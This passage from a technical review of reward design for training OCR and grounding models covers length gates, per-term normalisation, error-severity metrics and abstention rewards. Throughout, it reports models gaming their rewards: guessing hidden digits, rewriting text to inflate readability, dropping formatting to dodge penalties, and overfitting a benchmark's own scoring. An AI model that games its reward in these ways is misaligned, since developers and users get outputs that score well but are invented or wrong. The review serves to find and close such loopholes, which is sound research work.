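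The second rule is that a check on order must require content, because an empty sequence is trivially in order. OCRia-1's order term looks for known passages in the output, numbers them by their position in the reference, and finds the longest series of rising numbers, which can skip passages that are out of order. If the output has five passages in the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, the longest rising series is 1, 2, 3, 4, so its length is four. An output that contains only the first passage would score 1/1 if the program divided this length by the number of passages in the output, but 1/5 if it divided by the five in the reference.

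The third rule is that a check on counts or labels must require correct placement. Otherwise an answer with every element in the wrong place still scores well. OCRia-1's main chart term therefore measures the share of data values that the output puts under the right row and column headers. If a chart shows sales of 40 for paper and 85 for ink, a transcription that swaps the two numbers scores 0, even though it includes every number and label.

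A penalty can also give the worse of two answers a higher reward. OCRia-1 penalizes unfinished tables. If the penalty applied only to tables that the output opens but never closes, a model could avoid it by leaving the table out, and would lose less reward than if it had stopped near the table's end. The penalty therefore also applies when the output has far fewer rows than the table.

### Length gates

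Several of OCRia-1's content scores depend on finding the right material, and extra text costs them little or nothing. The developers multiply seven of these scores by a length gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how long the output is. For an output of n characters and a reference of m characters, the gate uses two ratios:

- long outputs: n / (m + 167). The output keeps full credit up to a ratio of 1.5, then loses it in a straight line until nothing is left at 4.
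- short outputs: (n + 250) / m. The output keeps full credit down to a ratio of 0.6, then loses it in a straight line until 30 per cent is left at 0.2.

A third factor removes credit in proportion to the share of the output that is runaway repetition. There is also a separate length penalty, which the program subtracts from the reward. On most pages it starts when the output is 1.3 times as long as the reference and reaches its maximum of 1 when the output is 2.3 times as long. For a reference of 3,000 characters, leaving repetition aside, the two mechanisms give:

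| Output length | Content credit kept | Length penalty, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 4,500 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6,000 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 12,000 | 0.08 | 1 |

For the 1,200-character output, the ratio is 1,450/3,000, or 0.48, which is about 71 per cent of the way from 0.2 to 0.6. The gate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.71, or 0.80. For the 6,000-character output, the ratio is 6,000/3,167, or 1.89, and the gate is (4 − 1.89)/2.5, or 0.84. The penalty starts at 3,900 characters, so this output is penalized for 2,100 surplus characters out of 3,000, or 0.70. A model that writes the page twice can still pass every presence test, but it loses some of the credit and is also penalized for length.

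The extra 250 characters protect short pages. If a page contains only a 100-character label and the model writes 300 characters, the ratio is 1.1 and the output keeps full credit. Without the allowance, the ratio would be 3 and the output would keep only 40 per cent of its credit.

Short outputs go through the gate but get no direct penalty, because such a penalty can give an empty output a higher reward than one with half of the page. Rangapur and colleagues don't explain how, but their first rule, which returns zero when there is nothing to compare, suggests one way. That rule is safe for a score, where zero is the worst result, but not for a penalty, where zero is the best. If half a page gets 0.20 in credit and a penalty of 0.25 for being short, its reward is −0.05, while an empty output that avoids the penalty under this rule gets 0. The gate can't cause this reversal, because half a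 page keeps part of its credit and 30 per cent of an empty output's zero credit is still zero. Other penalties can still pull a partial page below zero, so developers need to test the complete reward as well as each term.

### Why weights do not settle a term's influence

Once the terms work separately, the obvious way to combine them is to give each a weight and add them up. OCRia-1 sorts its 34 terms into 16 groups called panels and gives each panel a weight. But, as with Infinity-Parser's three equally weighted terms, a term's influence also depends on how much it varies within a group. Suppose content has a weight of 0.8 and formatting only 0.2:

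| Rollout | Content | Formatting | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising each term first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | −1.24 | +0.82 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.40 | −0.49 | +0.26 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.60 | +0.26 | −0.30 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.90 | +1.47 | −0.78 |

When the program adds the weighted terms first, formatting determines the whole ranking even though content has four times the weight, because the content scores differ by at most 0.03 while the formatting scores differ by 0.70.

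This happened in one of OCRia-1's training runs. Within ten steps, formatting contributed more to the ranking than any other term. The table term's contribution fell by half, and the table scores got worse.

If every rollout gets the same content score, only their formatting scores differ, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the formatting weight. Formatting scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 then give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, whether the weight is 0.2 or 0.001. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect in language-model agents when every attempt at a task fails and only a small auxiliary reward varies.

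Regrouping a reward's terms can also change their weights by accident. OCRia-1's panel weights always sum to one, so splitting one target into two panels lowers the weight of all the others. When the developers gave the formula term its own panel, its effective weight fell to a quarter.

Their safeguard is variance reweighting, which is meant to take weight away from things the model has already mastered. During training, the program keeps a running estimate of how much each panel varies within groups, combining 90 per cent of the previous estimate with 10 per cent of the current value. After 15 warm-up steps, it multiplies the panel's weight by the estimate divided by 0.05, but never by less than 0.3 or more than 1. A panel with an estimate of 0.04 keeps 80 per cent of its weight, and one with an estimate of 0.01 keeps the minimum of 30 per cent. The developers can exempt a panel that varies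 little because the model is stuck.

The reweighting formula leaves a panel that varies a lot at full weight, so it would not have restrained formatting in the failed run, though the developers present it as a guard against one dimension dominating. They also say it lets less common page elements contribute, but it could reduce the weight of rare ones. If one page in ten has a chart, and the chart panel's standard deviation is 0.2 on those pages and zero on the rest, the average is 0.02 and the panel loses 60 per cent of its weight. The hand-tuned weights and the exemptions presumably do much of the balancing, though the report doesn't give their values or test the reward without reweighting.

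### Normalising each term first

The last column of the table above shows the main alternative. The program standardises each term within the group, then applies the weights and adds. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, make the general case for this. They show that, in large groups with uncorrelated terms, the correlation between a term and the final advantage under ordinary GRPO is

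correlation = standard deviation of the term / standard deviation of the total reward

If two uncorrelated terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The terms' correlations with the sum are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first term has almost no effect on training. Normalising each term separately before adding them makes both correlations 1/√2, or about 0.71. Rescaling a term then has no effect, so developers don't have to tune the scales by hand. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Kimi K2.5 does, leaves the imbalance, because the term that varies more still produces the larger differences.

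Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The task poses the same balancing problem, though it involves no boxes or page images. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model rewrote the sentence in easy English instead of translating it, and scored 0.99 for readability. With separate normalisation, readability was 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. A language-model judge preferred the output of the model trained this way to the original model's in 68.8 per cent of comparisons, against 35.6 per cent for ordinary GRPO. The gap was smaller for another model, at 76.8 against 66.0 per cent.

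Work on other text tasks supports the same conclusion. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains models on mathematics without reference answers. It found that adding two rewards before normalising them lowered accuracy, because one reward dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately and then rescales the sum across the whole batch. This consistently beat ordinary GRPO in the paper's tests on tool use, mathematics and code.

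Yet normalising each term in this way failed for OCRia-1. Rangapur and colleagues did so in the run where the model stripped out its formatting to avoid the penalty for surplus styling. The method failed because most penalties are zero for nearly every rollout, so normalisation gives the few exceptions very large values. OCRia-1 uses twelve rollouts per page. If one of them incurs a penalty and the rest incur none, that rollout's normalised value is −√11, or about −3.3, whether the penalty is 0.02 or 0.9.

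The developers have since designed a revised version that leaves the penalties out of the normalisation, sets a minimum for the standard deviation, limits extreme values, and blends the result with the ordinary advantage. On stored groups of rollouts, it removed the penalties' excess influence and increased the influence of charts and tables. They have not trained a model with it, so whether it works in practice is unknown.

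Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding PI*, describe a more limited use of the same idea in GroundingPI, a four-billion-parameter model that locates objects, points and text. Its reward for boxes has two parts. The coverage score is an F1 score with partial credit for IoU. The strict score adds up several terms:

| Term in the strict score | Weight |
|---|---|
| F1, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.50 |
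| IoU of matched boxes | 0.25 |
| Valid format | 0.10 |
| Right number of boxes | 0.10 |
| Required order | 0.05 |
| Oversized boxes | −0.07 |
| Duplicate boxes | −0.03 |

The program normalises the two scores separately, adds them in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3, and normalises the result again across the batch. The strict score includes the penalties, so normalisation can't inflate them individually as it did for OCRia-1. For text, the program combines everything into a single score before normalising.

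GroundingPI's strict score gives some credit for a correct count regardless of placement, which breaks OCRia-1's third rule. If a photograph shows three mugs, an answer that puts three boxes on bare desk can earn 0.25 for format, count and order. But an answer that boxes one mug perfectly and misses the other two earns at least 0.40, so the honest partial answer still scores higher.

The coverage score doesn't do as well. Like Rex-Omni's reward, it lets several reference boxes match the same prediction, and Yu and colleagues note that it can exceed 1. For example, suppose three stacked plates have reference boxes 200 pixels square, each 40 pixels above the next. A single predicted box around the middle plate has an IoU of 1 with that plate and 0.67 with each of the others, so its coverage score is 2 × 2.33 / (1 + 3) = 1.17. Three perfect boxes score only 1. The strict score is higher for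 the three boxes, but its weight is 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the coverage score. If these are the only two rollouts, their normalised values are about ±0.71 on each score, and the single box comes out ahead with a combined value of 0.7 × 0.71 − 0.3 × 0.71 = +0.28.

Even so, GroundingPI scored 74.53 on Dense200, the set of crowded images, while the much larger GPT-6 Astra scored 65.04. That result reflects the whole training recipe, including a great deal of grounding data, so it does not show how much the two-part reward contributed.

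### Overlapping terms and competing goals

Normalising each term separately puts them on the same scale, but *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still reinforce each other. Suppose a document reward has two table scores that always agree and one unrelated text score. With equal weights, each table score has a correlation of 0.89 with the final advantage, while the text score has a correlation of 0.45. This could easily happen in OCRia-1, which has four closely related table scores. Panels help because the related terms in a panel share one weight.

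Weights can also fail when one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues found that a model often pursues the easy goal whatever the weights are, so they reward that goal only once the harder one reaches a threshold. For example, a document reward could give no credit for bold text until the transcription reaches an edit similarity of 0.9. This is stricter than a length gate and makes the priority clear, but a model that rarely reaches the threshold would learn little about formatting.

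Some developers avoid part of the problem by combining models instead of rewards. The final OCRia-1 is an average of several checkpoints, each stronger in different respects. *LightOnOCR* reports averaging two versions of LightOnOCR-2, one trained by reinforcement learning for boxes and the other for transcription. Moving the box model's weights a tenth of the way towards the transcription model raised its olmOCR-bench score from 80.2 to 80.8 but lowered the mean IoU of its boxes from 0.70 to 0.67. Box detection got worse beyond 40 per cent of the way and collapsed at 60. Averaging is easy to try because it needs no further training, and developers can choose the balance after seeing the results.

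### Pages that give no signal

If every rollout on a page gets the same scores, changing the weights cannot help. Pages where the scores differ only slightly are also a problem under GRPO. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates from such prompts disproportionately noisy. Removing these pages therefore seems sensible, and the developers of HunyuanOCR and MinerU2.5-Pro do so in different ways.

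Rangapur and colleagues tried two methods, with mixed results. The first kept only those pages, during training, on which the rollouts scored differently on one chosen objective. That objective gained influence, but the filter also removed pages that were useful for the others. This problem doesn't arise with a single reward, but when there are many terms, a page whose text every rollout gets right may still be the best available example for formatting.

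Before training, the second method set aside the 6,096 pages on which the starting model's eight samples agreed. A model trained without these pages did better than one trained on the full set at both points where the developers compared them, but its lead narrowed from the first to the second, and the two models improved in different respects. The developers kept the full set for OCRia-1, so 3,473 of its 11,234 training pages are pages on which the samples agreed.

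The 1,215 pages that the starting model transcribed uniformly badly are probably the riskiest to discard. If the model gets a page right in 5 per cent of attempts, all eight samples will fail about 66 per cent of the time, making the page look too hard to learn from. But a group of twelve rollouts has a 46 per cent chance of at least one success, which would get a large advantage. The 4,713 pages that the model already transcribes correctly are safer to drop, although some of them may help it keep its existing skills.

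## What users want that these metrics do not measure

Testing can remove loopholes from a reward, but users may still rank two answers differently than it does. An accountant cares more about the total on an invoice than about the notice at the bottom of the page, and a pharmacist would rather see a gap in a transcribed prescription than an invented dose. Edit distance and IoU don't account for either preference.

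### Errors that cost different amounts

One wrong digit in an invoice total lowers the edit similarity of a 2,000-character page by 0.0005. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an interest rate of 2.0% transcribed as 0.2%. Those two substitutions lower the similarity of a page of that length by only 0.001, but on a $100,000 loan they turn $2,000 of yearly interest into $200. The benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, which sells document parsing, and focuses on business documents that software agents read and act on, often without anyone checking the text first.

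The ParseBench team has the same objection to the usual table scores, including TEDS. These scores heavily penalise a change in column order, which leaves every value under its own header, but are lenient when headers move to the wrong columns. The team's alternative, TableRecordMatch, treats each row as a record whose values carry the names of their columns. It pairs the records in the output with those in the reference and counts the values that agree under the same name. For the earlier price list, with paper at 40.00 and ink at 85.00, the scores are:

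| Change | TEDS | TableRecordMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Columns in the opposite order | 0.40 | 1 |
| The two headers swapped, values unchanged | 0.80 | 0 |
| 85.00 read as 35.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

TEDS ranks these three changes in roughly the reverse of how a buyer would rank them. Swapping the headers labels "Paper" as a price and 40.00 as an item, while reversing the columns changes nothing that matters to the buyer.

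ParseBench supports its claims about harm with examples. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) measured some of the consequences for retrieval systems, in which a program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and a language model answers questions from them. Ten OCR systems transcribed 570 difficult documents (3,402 pages), while the rest of the pipeline stayed the same.

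In one contract, a delivery period of ninety days and a daily penalty of $5,000 were struck out and replaced with sixty days and $2,000. The transcription kept every word but lost the strikethroughs, so the clause read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model failed to identify which terms applied and attributed the confusion to drafting errors. If the reference marks struck-out text with two tildes on each side, losing the marks around "ninety (90)" adds four to the edit distance, while leaving out "days" and the space before it adds five, although the clause would still make sense.

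On documents where this kind of styling carries meaning, the OCR systems averaged 82.9 per cent for transcription, but only 52.8 per cent of the answers were right. Those percentages measure different things, so a more informative comparison is between answers to the same questions with different transcriptions. When PaddleOCR-VL's output replaced a perfect transcription, answer accuracy fell by 41.2 points, while the share of the evidence retrieved fell by only 10.6. The system was mostly still finding the right passage, but the passage no longer contained the styling it needed to answer.

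Other errors did less harm. On watermarked pages, the transcription score averaged 80.5 per cent, but 90.2 per cent of the answers were right, probably because the language model could infer damaged words from context. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) had already separated semantic noise from formatting noise and tested how answers change as each increases. The exact sizes of the effects in the newer study are less certain, because a language model graded the answers and the paper gives the accuracy with a perfect transcription as 100 per cent in one analysis and 89.76 per cent in another.

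### Putting a price on each error

The simplest remedy is to give important fields more weight. Suppose a developer gives the invoice total a weight of 0.7 and the supplier, date and invoice number 0.1 each. If one wrong digit leaves the total with an edit similarity of 0.875, the reward falls by 0.7 × 0.125, or about 0.09, which is less than the 0.10 lost by leaving out the supplier. The extra weight has little effect on wrong digits unless the developer also requires an exact match for the total, in which case one wrong digit lowers the reward by the full 0.7.

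Scoring the total by exact match gives no partial credit for a nearly correct answer. Weighting fields also takes work, because someone has to decide which fields matter in each kind of document and mark them in the references. An auditor who looks up invoices by number would need different weights from the accountant who pays them. A model trained with one set of weights may do worse on fields that its developers considered minor.

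*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also from LlamaIndex, sets out how much each kind of error should lower a page's score. A critical error, such as a wrong value in a form, must lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100, however long the page is. A major error, such as a missing value whose caption is still there, must lower it by at least 5 points, and a minor one, such as a typo, by between 1 and 25. Harmless changes, such as writing 1,250 as 1250, must not lower it at all. The ranges overlap, so a metric could satisfy the policy and still deduct 20 points for a typo but only 10 for a wrong value.

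To build the metric, the team made one change at a time to accurate transcriptions and checked how far the score fell. Coding agents then revised the scoring program wherever it missed the target, and people reviewed the revisions. For example, an early version treated a change from 35 to 3.5 as rewording. After a revision, this error lowered the score by at least ten points on 98 per cent of 45 test tables, up from 56 per cent.

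The final score is the lower of two numbers. One measures how much of the page the output contains, and the other is a cap that starts at 1 and falls with every serious error the program detects. One OCR system invented a table of percentages. The first ParseBench gave its output 98.6 for faithfulness, and gave the same score to an output without the invented table. The new metric gave the output with the invented table 58.7 and the other 100.

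The results also show how fixing one flaw can introduce another. The table score in the first ParseBench, which averages TableRecordMatch with a structural score, penalised 80 per cent of the harmless changes in the new tests, while its replacement penalised none. But the team tuned the new metrics on the same tests, so the figures don't show how the metrics handle errors that nobody anticipated. The company, whose own parser comes first in the resulting ranking, also set the severity levels by its own judgement and has yet to test whether they match the damage that errors do in later use.

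ParseBench-2 is a benchmark, and its cap would cause problems in a training reward. If every critical error lowered the cap by ten points, a rollout with ten such errors and one with fifteen would both score 0, and GRPO would not reinforce one over the other. If two rollouts had the same low cap, the one that got more of the rest of the page right would not receive a higher reward either. Subtracting the penalties from the content score would avoid both problems, though a page with many errors could then have a negative reward.

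### One page, two correct transcriptions

Setting penalties for errors assumes that people agree on what counts as an error, and they disagree even about headers, footers and page numbers. Poznanski and colleagues reward olmOCR 2 for leaving them out, which suits users who want continuous text across pages. LightOnOCR-2's developers reward keeping them because they want the output to include everything visible on the page. A book title that interrupts a sentence on every page is a nuisance, but a header containing "Draft" or an account number may be what the user is looking for.

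Suppose a page has 1,940 characters of main text and 60 of headers and footers. An otherwise perfect transcription that omits the headers and footers scores 0.97 if the reference includes them and 1 if it doesn't, while a complete transcription gets the opposite scores. If the rollouts in a GRPO group differ only in whether they keep the headers and footers, the developer's choice of reference alone determines which ones training reinforces.

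The choice to keep or drop headers and footers also affects benchmark rankings. Poznanski and colleagues report that Nanonets-OCR2-3B scored 32.1 on olmOCR-bench's header and footer tests, while the other systems they compared scored at least 86. These tests fail only when the header or footer text appears in the output, so the model lost points for transcribing text that was on the page. Its overall score was 69.5, well behind Marker, MinerU and DeepSeek-OCR, which scored between 75.2 and 76.1. Its average over the other seven categories is 74.8, about level with Marker and ahead of the other two. *LightOnOCR* omits the header and footer category from its results for that reason, although the omission helps a model that keeps headers.

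LightOnOCR-2 takes no task prompt, so users can't tell it whether to include headers and footers. Developers could instead state this choice in the prompt during training and score each rollout against a matching reference. If the references already label headers and footers, as olmOCR 2's generated HTML does, a program can produce both versions from the same page.

Training takes more work because the model needs examples of both instructions, and every further yes-or-no choice, such as whether to keep line breaks, doubles the number of combinations. Ten such choices give 1,024 combinations, so a user could easily ask for one that the model has never seen. The model could also misapply an instruction, for example by deleting a chapter title because it looks like a running header.

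One compromise that needs only one reference per page is to train the model to transcribe everything and tag headers and footers. Users can easily delete tagged text, and a wrong tag does less damage than a missing line, which they can't recover from the output. Tagging wouldn't help with choices that affect the whole text, such as whether to modernise the spelling of an old book.

### Clicks, crops and ambiguous phrases

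With boxes, the gap between the metric and the use is clearest on screens. A click works anywhere on a button, and as Zhou and colleagues found, rewarding hits makes a model's boxes shrink while rewarding IoU makes them grow. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-C²*, keep both rewards but give the hit more weight. Their model writes a click point and a box, and the reward is

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.6 × click + 0.3 × IoU

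Whether the click lands on the target determines 60 per cent of the click term, and the rest of that term falls with distance. A hit therefore contributes 0.36 of the total reward, compared with 0.30 for a perfect box. If two rollouts click about equally far from the target and only one hits it, that rollout gets the higher reward, however good the other's box is.

The size of the predicted box matters because the system zooms in on the area around the click if the box covers less than 3 per cent of the screenshot. It can zoom in once more if the target still looks small. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with many tiny targets in professional software, a three-billion-parameter model scored 46.4 per cent with zooming and 37.0 per cent without. Scaling each crop to the size of the predicted box gave 43.8 per cent, so keeping a fixed amount of context worked better. Li and colleagues argue that strict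 IoU rewards produce crops so tight that a small error leaves out the target entirely, and that rewards for coverage produce crops too large to help.

Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, trained a model that can crop and enlarge parts of a screenshot up to three times before it clicks. Suppose the target is a button 40 pixels square. A crop 400 pixels square around it also shows the neighbouring labels, which the model may need to identify the button, but its IoU is 1,600/160,000 = 0.01. A 40-pixel crop placed 30 pixels too far to the right loses three-quarters of the button, yet it has a higher IoU of 400/2,800 = 0.14.

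To correct this, they score each crop with

crop score = 0.6 × IoU + 0.4 if the crop contains the centre of the target

The wide crop now scores 0.41 and the misplaced one 0.09. The reward includes a bonus of 0.2 if the target fills less than 5 per cent of the image, the final click is right, and the best crop scores at least 0.2.

A crop of the entire screen also satisfies this rule, because it contains the centre of the target. Yao, Qiu and colleagues rely on a separate overlap reward to favour tighter crops. But that reward subtracts 0.05 for each crop and can't go below zero, so the 400-pixel crop, with an IoU of 0.01, gets no overlap reward. The bonus and the overlap reward therefore add up to the same amount for the useful crop as for a crop of the whole screen.

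The team compared versions of the reward on clicking and on PerceptionBench, which asks questions about images other than screenshots:

| Training | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | PerceptionBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.56 | 42.10 |
| Reward for correct clicks and format | 79.19 | 40.87 |
| The same, plus overlap | 79.25 | 41.63 |
| The same, plus overlap and bonus | 79.70 | 43.26 |
| The same, plus overlap, bonus and a text critic | 80.39 | 45.07 |

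Rewarding only the final click slightly improved clicking but did not improve results on other images, while using every reward term improved both. PerceptionBench has about 3,000 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives each score a margin of error of nearly two points. The differences between consecutive rows of the table are therefore uncertain, but the 4.2-point difference between the second row and the last is harder to attribute to chance.

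An ambiguous phrase can have more than one correct box. If the phrase is "the mug" and the photograph shows two mugs, the reference box surrounds whichever one the annotator chose, and a perfect box around the other scores 0, even though nobody made a mistake. Training then teaches the model the annotators' habits, such as choosing the larger or more central object.

When a phrase could refer to either of two mugs, storing both boxes and taking the higher IoU would let the reward accept either one, but someone has to find the ambiguous phrases first. If they label too many phrases ambiguous, the reward will accept the wrong mug for phrases that did identify one. In a conversation, the best answer may be to ask which mug the user meant, but no overlap score can credit a model for doing so.

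### Guessing at unreadable text

Suppose a stain hides the 5 in an invoice total of 1,250.00, and the model has no idea which digit is underneath. It can leave the digit out, write a question mark or pick a digit at random. The reference contains the true total, so the expected scores are:

| What the model writes | Expected edits | Expected edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in place of the digit | 1 | 0.875 |
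| A question mark | 1 | 0.875 |
| A random digit | 0.9 | 0.8875 |

Under edit distance, a model can score better by guessing blindly than by leaving text out. Omitting k characters adds k edits, while a guess of the same length or shorter adds at most k, and fewer if any of it is right. A guess can score worse than an omission only when it is longer than the missing text. For example, eight made-up letters in place of a five-letter name can add eight edits, while a gap adds five.

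GRPO strengthens the preference for guessing over omitting, because a single lucky guess in a group of omissions gets a large advantage. A language model's guesses are also much better than random, because it can predict which names and prices are likely. They therefore earn more reward in training, and readers are less likely to notice that they are invented.

In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the reference answer instead of the metric. They blurred or covered characters in images of receipts, identity cards and other documents, and labelled each character in the answer by how readable it still was. The model should write clear characters normally, write partly hidden but recognisable characters and mark them as doubtful, and leave a space for characters that nobody could recognise. Edit distance then penalises a guess at an unrecognisable character but not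 a space.

The reward combines edit similarity for the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final answer. In one of the paper's examples, one digit on a nutrition label is covered. An existing model reported 54.1g of carbohydrate, while the trained model reported only the 5 and the .1g, and marked the digit between them as hidden.

The team first trained a seven-billion-parameter model by SFT on worked examples of this kind of reading, then applied GRPO. On their test of 400 damaged images, the model averaged 52.20 across the three scores after SFT and 58.05 after GRPO, compared with 30.21 for GPT-4o. Much of its lead over GPT-4o must come from practice with the task and its unusual answer format. The improvement over the starting model is unclear because the paper lists identical scores in every column for the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of that model, which looks like a copying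 error.

Comparing different parts of the reward is more informative:

| Training | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 |
| GRPO, reward for clear characters only | 50.64 | 44.15 | 53.34 |
| GRPO, reward for the final answer only | 51.06 | 54.06 | 54.24 |
| GRPO, all three rewards | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 |

Rewarding only the clear characters lowered the score on unclear ones by 13 points from its level after SFT. The model had learned to handle damaged text from the SFT examples, and a reward that didn't cover damaged characters undid some of this learning. With all three rewards, the model improved everywhere, and its results on standard OCR tests hardly changed.

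The paper describes the 28-point lead over GPT-4o as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy", but the figure is an average of similarity scores. Users can't tell from it how often the model still invents a character, or how often it leaves a readable one blank. The second error, excessive caution, is the one this kind of reward is most likely to introduce.

Labelling takes the most work. The program recorded which characters it had damaged, but deciding whether each was still readable took judgement. For some of the images, He and colleagues used two models to judge this and sent the cases where they disagreed to human reviewers. Labelling real stains and faded ink would take much more of this work, because nobody has the undamaged original.

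Developers can reward abstention on whole fields without labelling what is readable. A correct value earns 1, the answer "unreadable" earns 0, and a wrong value earns −c. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0 only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of c = 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with c = 9 when it is more than 90 per cent sure. A hospital could choose a higher penalty than a library that wants its archive to be searchable. The risk of too much abstention is greatest early in training, when the model gets most hard fields wrong. If it abstains once and its other attempts at a field are wrong, the abstention gets a large advantage, so the model may learn to give up on fields it could have learned to read. Starting with a small penalty and raising it later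 should reduce this risk.

Sometimes the fault is in the data and can be fixed without changing the reward. An error in olmOCR's data loader skipped all blank pages, so the model was never trained on one and invented text when given one in use. Poznanski and colleagues fixed the loader and retrained the model. Its benchmark score stayed at 78.5, so anyone choosing a model by that score would have missed the difference.

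### Adding a model as judge

A judge model can assess the whole output and catch errors that no rule covers. Kimi K2.5's training uses generative reward models in addition to signals that rules can verify, and HunyuanOCR-1.5's training also includes a judging reward. Judge models take far more computing time than rules, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

Doulcet and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether a model could judge the severity of transcription errors. They showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a page and two transcriptions and asked which was better. It usually preferred a correct transcription to a faulty one. But when both had errors, it chose the one with the more severe error in 29 per cent of comparisons, and it often picked a winner when the only difference was harmless. Comparisons between two faulty transcriptions matter most for GRPO, because nearly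 every rollout of a long page contains some mistake. The team tried only one model and took one judgement per pair, so a stronger judge or a more detailed prompt might do better.

The text critic in the work of Yao, Qiu and colleagues has a more limited role. It scores the model's written reasoning for things such as focus and use of feedback, but it is not given the image or the target, so it can't be used to check whether the model looked at the right button. To compensate, a rule counts the critic's score only if the final click is correct. Adding the critic to the other terms raised the PerceptionBench score by 1.8 points and the clicking score by 0.7.

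Under this arrangement, a rollout with a wrong click gets no credit for fluent reasoning, but the critic still ranks correct rollouts that tie on everything else. Yao, Qiu and colleagues keep its influence small by not dividing advantages by the standard deviation. With that division, a slight difference in the critic's scores could affect training as strongly as the difference between a hit and a miss.

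### The case for simple metrics

Most of the remedies in this section are better rules. TableRecordMatch compares values under their headers, the crop score checks whether the crop contains the centre of the target, and He and colleagues compute ordinary edit distance against a more careful reference. All of them run without a judge and can be inspected.

Simple scores also track usefulness fairly well when models differ a lot. On historical books, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcription score of 0.0, and only 8.6 per cent of the answers based on its text were right. HunyuanOCR scored 84.7, and 83.5 per cent of the answers were right. Edit distance becomes a poor measure of usefulness mainly when few errors remain and their kind matters more than their number. A more elaborate reward is probably not worth the effort for a model that still garbles every third line.

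Adding better rules gives up some of this simplicity. ParseBench-2's metrics have so many interacting rules that its report includes explanations written by coding agents. OCRia-1's 34 reward terms needed their own programme of tests. So it seems sensible to start with IoU or edit similarity, add a rule for each serious error that users report, and use a judge only when nobody can write the rule.

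Even when a judge scores the output, someone has to decide what it is for and specify that in the reference, the prompt or the judge's instructions. A page image doesn't show whether its reader wants the running headers, which fields will trigger a payment, or how sure the model should be before it fills in a missing digit.

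## Checking whether the trained model is better

A rising reward shows only that the model is getting better at earning the reward, which is what GRPO trains it to do. For example, the format-only reward that Yao and colleagues tested rose far more than accuracy did. To tell whether a model has improved at the task, developers need measurements that training did not directly optimize.

Developers can start with a metric that isn't part of the reward. If the reward is edit similarity, they can count the paragraphs, tables and formulas that are missing altogether. Zu and colleagues did this for P2TPO and found that a model scoring 93.12 on OmniDocBench still left out 0.95 per cent of the elements they counted. A second text-similarity score is a much weaker check, because such scores tend to rank models similarly. In *RankShift*, Afolabi and Lee (2026) ranked 16 document models by edit distance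 and by BLEU and METEOR, two scores from machine translation. On average, two of these rankings put nearly nine in ten pairs of models in the same order.

Testing on different kinds of documents is a stronger check. In the same study, dots.ocr ranked first on OmniDocBench as a whole but tenth on academic papers, and the models' rankings on academic papers were almost unrelated to their rankings on research reports. A test set drawn from the same collection as the training pages is therefore a poor guide to performance on documents from elsewhere. The test for an invoice reader should use invoices from suppliers that are not in the training data.

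Developers should also plot output length and the number of boxes throughout training, each as a ratio to the reference, since both were early signs of the detection and recall failures described earlier. A model that missed half the mugs before training should draw more boxes afterward, but not three times as many as there are mugs.

People then need to read some of the outputs. A random sample shows how common each fault is, and a second sample, taken from the images where the reward rose most, shows whether training rewarded failures. Larger samples can rule out rarer faults. If readers find no invented totals in 30 invoices, the true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If they find none in 300, that upper limit falls to about 1 per cent.

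Finally, developers should retest the model's earlier abilities one category at a time, because an average can hide a loss. When Poznanski and colleagues changed the SFT data for olmOCR 2, the overall score on olmOCR-bench barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.3, but the score on mathematics papers fell from 78.6 to 70.8 while the score on tables rose from 72.9 to 77.9. Reinforcement learning can cause similar losses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that long training on real images can erode a model's grounding while its benchmark gains persist.

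### Gains that follow the metric

Rangapur and colleagues compared OCRia-1 with eight other document-parsing systems, and the results for olmOCR 2 look like a clear case of a model that learned its own test. Its reward uses the scoring rules of olmOCR-bench, where it scores 83.1 on the table and formula categories. On ParseBench it scores 0.43 out of 1. These are six of the nine systems:

| Model | olmOCR-bench, tables and formulas | ParseBench mean | Tables | Charts | Text formatting | Text content |
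|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRia-1 | 90.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 90.2 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| LightOnOCR-3-4B | 90.1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
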